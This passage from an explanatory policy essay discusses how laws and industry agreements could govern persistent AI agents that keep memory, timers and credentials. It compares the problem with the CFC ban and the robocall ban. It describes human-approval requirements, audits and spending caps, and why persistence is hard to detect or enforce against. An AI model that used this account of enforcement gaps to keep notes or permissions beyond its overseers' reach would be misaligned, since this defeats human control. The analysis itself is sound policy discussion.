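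These pressures could sustain an agreement under which firms limit what an agent can do without approval and keep records that others can check. A firm that broke that agreement would save a little labour and bear most of the losses itself. The same pressures would not sustain a stricter agreement to do without memory or timers.

### What the law could enforce

A law against persistence would be hard to enforce directly. An agent's memory can be a text file on someone's own computer, and the timer that restarts the agent can be a standard part of the operating system. An inspector who found the file would have to show that the agent wrote it, since a clerk's notes on suppliers might look much the same. The law would need an exception for ledgers, tickets and emails, and a firm could then move the agent's notes into one of those.

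Regulating what an agent does to other people would be easier. A bank can refuse a payment that lacks a named person's approval, whatever software prepared it. Regulators can inspect the relatively few companies that sell hosted agents and require them to make stored credentials expire by default. Inspections and expiry rules would not reach someone who runs open-source software at home, but that person would still need a bank to move money.

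Governments have so far asked for oversight rather than limits on persistence. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments by AI companies, dates from the day Dots launched in September 2026. Reuters reported in December that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. An auditor might well ask how a company's agents store permissions, but none of these steps limits what the agents may keep.

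In November the British Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain plans to propose an international compact covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks. A persistent agent with a spending cap and a weekly review could satisfy the requirement for human control. That requirement would limit persistence only if governments decided that people could not control an agent that writes its own notes.

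Governments have restrained profitable technologies before. Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were widely used in refrigerators and spray cans when scientists found that they destroyed the ozone layer. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, countries agreed to cut production and to restrict trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out. Competition did not break the agreement, and every member of the United Nations eventually joined.

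The comparison with CFCs is encouraging in one respect, because manufacturers could sell other chemicals that did the same job and customers gave up very little. Firms that use AI could likewise keep most of an agent's benefits while a person decides which of its notes and permissions last. But a limit on CFCs was easier to enforce, since a handful of companies made most of them and scientists could detect cheating by measuring the air. Anyone with some programming skill can give a model a memory, and no instrument detects it from outside. CFCs also did the same harm wherever they were released, while some of what an agent keeps, such as notes about freight charges, is harmless.

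Automated telephone calls are a closer comparison because they are also cheap, easy to hide and useful to honest businesses. A 1991 American law bans most prerecorded sales calls to homes without the recipient's consent and lets people sue for $500 or more per call. Americans still receive billions of automated calls a month. Many are legal, such as pharmacy reminders, but a large number are illegal and often come from callers abroad using false numbers.

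Few people conclude from this that the ban was a mistake. Well-known companies mostly obey it because they have names, assets and customers who can sue. Since 2021, large telephone companies have also had to verify that calls come from the numbers they display, which moves some of the enforcement to businesses that regulators can find. A rule that people must approve certain actions by AI agents would probably work similarly. The invoicing firm would follow it, its bank could help enforce it, and an anonymous operator like the one behind MJ Rathbun would often get away with ignoring it.
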